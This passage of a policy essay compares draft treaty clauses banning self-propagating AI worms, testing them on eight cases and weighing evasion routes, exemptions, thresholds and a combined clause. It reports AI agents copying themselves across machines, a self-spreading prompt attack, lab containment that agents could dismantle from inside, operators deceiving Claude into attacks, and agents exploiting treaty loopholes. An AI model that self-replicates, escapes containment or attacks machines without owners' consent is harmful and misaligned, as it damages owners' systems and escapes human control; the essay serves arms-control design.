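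The United States and China could give the technical question to the staff of their incident channel. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who might work in existing AI safety institutions. He added that both governments would first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Each side could analyse the same samples separately and compare results before either made an accusation. The two sides can exchange samples without revealing much about their own networks. Logs and provider records would be harder to share, but an accuser needs them to distinguish a worm from a relayed attack.

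A joint finding that a program is spreading by itself would be useful even if nobody could name the program's author. Companies could block it, owners could clean their machines, and a hosting country could shut down a server that supported it. A finding that a state had broken the treaty would still require proof of who sent the program, or at least that the state knew about such a server on its territory and refused to act.

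## Four draft clauses tested on the same cases

Proving who sent a worm helps an accuser only if the sender had signed a treaty that covers what the worm did. The four clauses below are examples of such language, invented for comparison, and each is built around a different element. No government or organisation has proposed them. Each is shorter than a real treaty article would be, which makes its gaps easier to see.

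- A (copying): No party shall use software that copies itself to another computer without the consent of that computer's owner.
- B (authorisation): No party shall use an AI system that replicates without explicit human authorisation.
- C (observed spread): No party shall conduct an operation that uses compromised machines to compromise further machines, for two or more generations, without a separate human decision for each.
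- D (placement of models): No party shall install the means to run an AI model on computers without their owners' consent, for use in attacks.

The observed-spread clause starts the count of generations with the operator's first victims. The authorisation clause is the closest to existing wording. It shortens the line on replication in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* and drops the requirement of human assistance.

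| Case | A. Copying | B. Authorisation | C. Observed spread | D. Placement of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Worm with built-in exploits | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| 2. Worm that carries its own model | Caught | Disputed | Caught | Caught |
| 3. Malware that queries a hosted model | Caught | Disputed | Caught | Missed |
| 4. Remote model that installs a smaller one | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Caught |
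| 5. Sub-agents that start none | Disputed | Disputed | Missed | Disputed |
| 6. Operator's central server | Missed | Missed | Disputed | Missed |
| 7. Self-copying prompt | Disputed | Missed | Disputed | Missed |
| 8. Authorised test or cluster manager | Missed | Disputed | Disputed | Missed |

"Missed" is sometimes the right result. A ban on self-propagation should not cover case 8, and in cases 5 and 6 the captured machines do not spread anything by themselves. Cases 2, 3 and 4 matter most because a model drives the attack and there are many victims. No single clause covers all three beyond dispute, but the placement clause does when combined with either the observed-spread clause or the copying clause. The choice between these two pairs depends on how easily an attacker can evade them.

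### Why some cells are disputed

The authorisation clause does not clearly cover any of the eight cases, because it leaves open what a person has to authorise. In cases 2 to 5 somebody launched the operation, and a state could present the launch order as explicit authorisation. In case 3 it could also argue that the AI system never replicated, since the model stayed on its server. In case 4 it could also argue that the new system was a different one.

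Case 8 is disputed for the same reason. Suppose a company gives an AI agent one general instruction to add machines to its cluster, and the agent starts a copy of itself on each. If one instruction is enough, the company complies, but so does a worm's operator. If every copy needs its own authorisation, both are in breach. No reading separates them, because the clause depends on what the system's operator wants and not on what the owner of the receiving machine wants.

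The World Economic Forum (2025) published a list of red lines that avoids part of this problem. One bans AI systems from autonomously copying themselves, with no exception for authorised copying. A worm would break that rule even with a signed authorisation, but so would the company with the cluster. Another bans unauthorised access to computer systems by AI. It would cover cases 2 to 5, and case 6 when the AI itself breaks in, so it would also ban most AI-assisted espionage.

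The disputes over the copying clause are about the word "itself". In case 4 the remote agent may install its own harness and prompt with a different model, as Palisade Research's agents did. One side would argue that the agent copied itself because the harness is the same, and the other that it did not because the model is different. In case 5 the answer depends on whether the sub-agent is a duplicate of its parent or a specialised tool. In case 7 text copies itself, and a state could deny that text is software or that an assistant on the same server is "another computer".

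Under the observed-spread clause, the result in case 4 depends on where the attacks come from. If the remote model attacks every machine from its own server, there is one generation and no breach. If it works through captured machines, or if the smaller models start attacking, there is a second generation. Case 6 depends on whether the operator's approvals amount to a separate decision for each machine, which they probably did not in the GTG-1002 campaign. Case 7 depends on the meaning of "compromised", because Zha and Wang stress that their prompts spread "without traditional software exploitation".

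Case 8 is disputed under this clause because the clause does not mention consent. Penetration testers compromise machines, and an AI testing tool may go through several generations without a person choosing each target. Defining "compromise" as entry without the owner's permission solves this. The placement clause is disputed only in case 5, where the answer depends on whether the sub-agents run a model on the captured machines or query one elsewhere.

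### The cheapest way round each clause

A government can always redesign its software to comply with the letter of a treaty. The clauses differ in how burdensome the redesign is and how dangerous the resulting software is.

A state can get around the authorisation clause just by having an officer sign an order that allows the worm to spread to any machine it can reach. The worm then behaves exactly as it would have without the order. The order does name a person, but that person can be held responsible only if someone outside the government sees it.

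The copying clause is almost as easy to evade. Each captured machine can install a program that differs from the one that attacked it, or two different programs can install each other in turn. A worm directed by a model can write these variations as it spreads, as the Toronto agents sometimes did. This takes some extra queries and perhaps causes some failed installations. The danger is unchanged because the worm still has no centre that defenders could shut down.

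An attacker has two main ways around the observed-spread clause. A slow worm can keep its design if somebody approves each target, which takes one person a few hours a week at the Toronto worm's pace. A fast worm would need too many approvers, so its operator would have to attack every machine from servers the operator controls, and would lose easy access to computers inside private networks. In both designs, the spread stops if defenders cut the link to the attacker or if the person approving targets stops.

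The slow worm with an approver may still do as much damage as one without. If the clause exempted only steps in which a person chose the machine and gave the command, using an approver to get around it would take more work.

A military could also evade the clause by dividing the work among its units, which would make nobody safer. One unit compromises a thousand machines and hands them to a second unit, which uses them to compromise others and hands those on. If each unit's work counts as a separate "operation", each has produced only one generation. A run like those in Toronto, with chains of about five generations, would need a handful of handovers. The clause should therefore count generations along the chain of machines, regardless of who controls them at each step.

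An attacker can escape the placement clause by keeping the model on a server and spreading only the harness. Guan and colleagues argue that a worm running its model on stolen computers costs its operator nothing for each additional victim and is unaffected by a provider's refusals and usage limits. Keeping the model on a server gives up both advantages. The Toronto team used a pool of 30 GPUs for 15 runs, with about 20 copies in each. If the runs overlapped, that was roughly one GPU for every ten copies, and a worm with 100,000 copies would need about 10,000 GPUs at the same ratio. A state could afford that, but most criminals could not, although they might use stolen accounts with commercial providers.

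The placement clause also has a loophole. The criminals behind QUIETVAULT used AI tools that were already on the victim's computer, and an attacker who does this installs no model. For now this works only on some victims, but it will become easier as more computers come with a model that runs locally, and a worm that uses those models has no central server. The clause should cover using a model found on the machine as well as installing one.

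The best pair is therefore the observed spread and placement clauses. The main way to evade the copying clause still allows a worm that nobody can switch off, while the main ways to evade these two make an attacker rely on a server or a person that others can cut off.

### Banning use, possession or capability

All four clauses ban an act. A treaty could instead ban possessing such software, or building AI systems capable of spreading. Advocates of AI red lines use both approaches. An explainer on the OECD's AI policy site describes bans on use, which allow a system to be capable of imitating a person's voice but forbid anyone from directing it to impersonate someone. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists "cyber-offensive capabilities" among the areas for red lines. Groups at its workshop also considered whether anyone could measure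 what a line forbade.

The weakness of a capability ban is that capability is hard to measure, as Cohen's proof about viruses shows. A possession ban is hard to enforce because a worm is only a file, whereas missiles need factories and launch sites. Security companies and researchers also keep such files for legitimate reasons. Symantec held thousands of Stuxnet samples, and the University of Toronto is working out how to let approved researchers request the code of its AI worm.

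Supporters of a possession ban would reply that a use ban applies too late. A state could build a worm, test it and keep it ready for a war, and the first breach might be the disaster the treaty was meant to prevent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) bans more than use for this reason. It is an annotated draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, a threat to human survival. Scher and colleagues think one such system anywhere could be fatal, so their draft bans developing it and any activities that bring it closer.

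The world recovered from NotPetya, a destructive worm. An AI worm could do much more damage, but a rule that deters most uses would be worth having even if it occasionally failed.

The ban on blinding lasers offers a middle course. It forbids states to use the weapons or transfer them to anybody but, as Scher and colleagues point out, does not prohibit testing such a laser or making one by accident. A ban on transferring self-propagating agents would address the risk that a military worm ends up with criminals, as the American exploit behind WannaCry did, though that exploit was leaked, not transferred under a contract. The ban on transfers would need an exception for sending samples to people who defend networks, or it would repeat the mistake of the Wassenaar control on intrusion software.

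A ban on spreading also applies earlier than a ban on damage would. If a state's worm has spread through another country's power companies and lies dormant, the state is in breach before anyone orders an attack.

### Exemptions for tests and contained research

If the ban covers only use on other people's computers, most research needs no exemption. The Toronto worm spread through simulated machines that belonged to the laboratory, so the researchers needed no one else's consent. Under a possession ban, the same team would have needed special permission, and states would have an obvious reason to call their weapons programmes research. Guan and colleagues also suggest adapting their worm to find and repair weaknesses. A ban on use alone would let a company run such a tool on its own network, but would not let a state release one to clean other people's computers.

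Consent to a penetration test should be given in writing before the test and list the systems or networks the testers may enter, so that the exemption covers only what was permitted. This limit matters when a test goes wrong. An exemption for anything done "for testing purposes" would have covered the Mythos 5 package that ran on 15 real systems, but an exemption based on the consent of those systems' owners would not have.

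A clause on contained research needs to define "contained." The Toronto team put its barriers on the physical servers that ran the simulated machines, because an agent that controls a simulated machine can remove any barrier inside it. The servers blocked outgoing traffic by default and supplied software from a stored collection, so that the agents appeared to have internet access. A separate program checked that the barriers were still in place and restored them if necessary. A treaty could require that the software under test be unable to alter its own barriers, and leave the methods to an annex.

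An agent could still escape from a laboratory. Treating every escape as a breach would give governments a reason to hide accidents, but excusing them all would let a state call a deliberate release an accident. A reasonable compromise is to require the state to report the escape at once, hand over a sample and help stop the spread, and to find it in breach if it does not. The incident channel between the United States and China could carry the report.

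### Numerical thresholds

James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, doubts that AI is ready for numerical limits. His subject is AI and biological weapons, but his argument is general. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among states that restrict missile exports, bases its limits on range and payload, but Lewis thinks nobody understands AI well enough to write thresholds that would last. He therefore considers calls for an international agreement premature. He also warns that numbers can favour one side. In talks on conventional weapons, he writes, China took care to propose thresholds that covered American weapons and not Chinese ones.

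Recent results support him on ability thresholds. A treaty with a limit of a 50% success rate in Palisade Research's test would have left out Opus 4 and covered its successor, Opus 4.6.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a trained system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit the amount of computation instead. Their draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and requires monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. They argue that fixed numbers prevent disputes over the meaning of words, and they cite the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

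A fixed limit on training computation goes out of date quickly. By Scher and colleagues' own figures, better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year, so after four years 10<sup>24</sup> operations would produce a model as capable as one that needs about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> today (3<sup>4</sup> = 81). This is one reason why the draft also restricts research. A training limit would do little about worms in any case, because the Toronto worm used a model that anyone could already download, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are public.

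The number in the observed-spread clause, two generations, is different because it counts events, and it means the same whether the attacking model is weak or strong. Lewis's objection therefore has little force against it, though it would have more against a speed threshold. A ban on worms that infect more than 1,000 machines an hour would have covered Code Red I but not the Toronto worm, which started about 20 copies in a week.

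### A technical annex that the parties can amend

Software is easier to change than a treaty, so drafters often put technical details in an annex with a simpler amendment procedure. The MIRI draft is a useful model. Its second article defines 20 terms. Some definitions are complete, while others, such as that of AI chips, end with a note that an annex would have to make them more precise.

The draft has three speeds of change:

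1. A technical body proposes new definitions and methods. A council, whose first members are the United States and China, oversees it, and either country can veto a change.
2. If delay would create a security risk, the head of the technical body can change certain limits immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.
3. Changes to the purposes of the main articles need the agreement of every council member, and a conference reviews the whole agreement every three years.

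Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent because it has a simpler procedure for technical changes than for amendments. They contrast it with the Outer Space Treaty, which has never been formally amended.

The main text of a treaty on self-propagation should contain the terms that determine what states give up, namely the ban on spreading, the role of consent and the requirement that a person direct each attack. The annex could list the kinds of system that count, such as virtual machines, user accounts, software packages and AI assistants. It could also describe what software counts as a means to run a model and what records can show that a person chose a target.

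The weakness of this arrangement is that a government whose new worm was not covered by the annex could veto the amendment to include it, and an emergency change would expire after 30 days. The drafters can reduce this problem by putting a general definition in the main text and treating the annex as a list of examples. The accused could then cite an omission from the list in its defense, but the omission would not settle the case.

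Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and might cover a spellchecker, but they fear that a narrow one would encourage developers to build something just outside it. The observed-spread clause avoids this problem because it does not mention AI. Only the placement clause needs a definition of an AI model.

### A combined clause and the case against it

With these repairs, a combination of observed spread and placement might read as follows:

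1. No party shall conduct, order or knowingly assist an operation that uses a compromised system to compromise another, unless a person chose that other system and gave the command to attack it. A model's output is not a person's choice or command.
2. No party shall install the means to run an AI model on a system without consent, or use a model already there without consent, in order to support attacks.
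3. To compromise a system means to take control of it, or to make it carry out or pass on instructions, without the consent of whoever has the right to decide what runs on it. The annex gives examples of systems.

The first paragraph needs no numerical threshold, because using one compromised system to compromise another already produces a second generation. The two prohibitions cover cases 1 to 4. Case 5 is a breach only if the sub-agents run a model on the captured machines. Case 6 is lawful under the treaty as long as people pick the targets, though it may break other laws. Case 7 is a breach because the owners never agreed to pass on the attacker's text. The definition of compromise exempts case 8.

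The words "in order to support attacks" raise the problem of intent again. One solution could follow the second article of the MIRI draft, under which anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The parties could similarly presume that a model running on a stranger's computer without consent is there to support attacks, and leave the accused to show otherwise.

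Intelligence services will probably object most. An operation run like the GTG-1002 campaign, but through captured machines, would violate the first paragraph even though nothing spread by itself. Drafters could satisfy the agencies by accepting an officer's approval of targets the software selected, but any wording that does this would also permit the slow worm with an approver.

Military planners have a different complaint, that the combined clause would forbid any successor to Stuxnet. Nobody could have directed each step of Stuxnet, because its targets were offline. Supporters of other AI agreements may also object. The MIRI draft lets states use cyber operations to sabotage a forbidden AI project, and it cites Stuxnet as a precedent. If both treaties were in force, the combined clause might prohibit the best means of carrying out sabotage that the MIRI draft allows.

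Some governments will ask why a treaty about AI also bans conventional worms. Limiting the first paragraph to operations that use a model would answer that objection. But accusers would then have to prove that a model was involved, and worms that AI had written in advance would fall outside the ban. If the parties insist on the limit, the clause would still cover worms that adapt to each target, which are the newer threat.

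The clause would not bind criminals, and most states might never join. Besides prohibition, Dubber and Lazar propose limiting the spread of such agents, using AI for defence, and keeping essential services able to run without digital systems. These measures work even against attackers who are not bound by a treaty. A treaty adds a duty for each party to act against groups on its own territory, and "knowingly assist" would cover a government that leaves a worm's server running after receiving good evidence of it.

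The combined clause may also lead states or their agents to search for gaps that its drafters did not foresee. The legal article *Treaty-Following AI* warns that AI agents might exploit loopholes in a treaty, whether or not a state had told them to. It proposes designing agents that carry out their instructions except where doing so would break a named treaty. Such an agent could often tell that it was running on a captured machine and refuse to attack the next one, but it would find it harder to tell whether the owner had consented. A military unit could deceive its agent about the owner's consent, as GTG-1002's operators deceived Claude.
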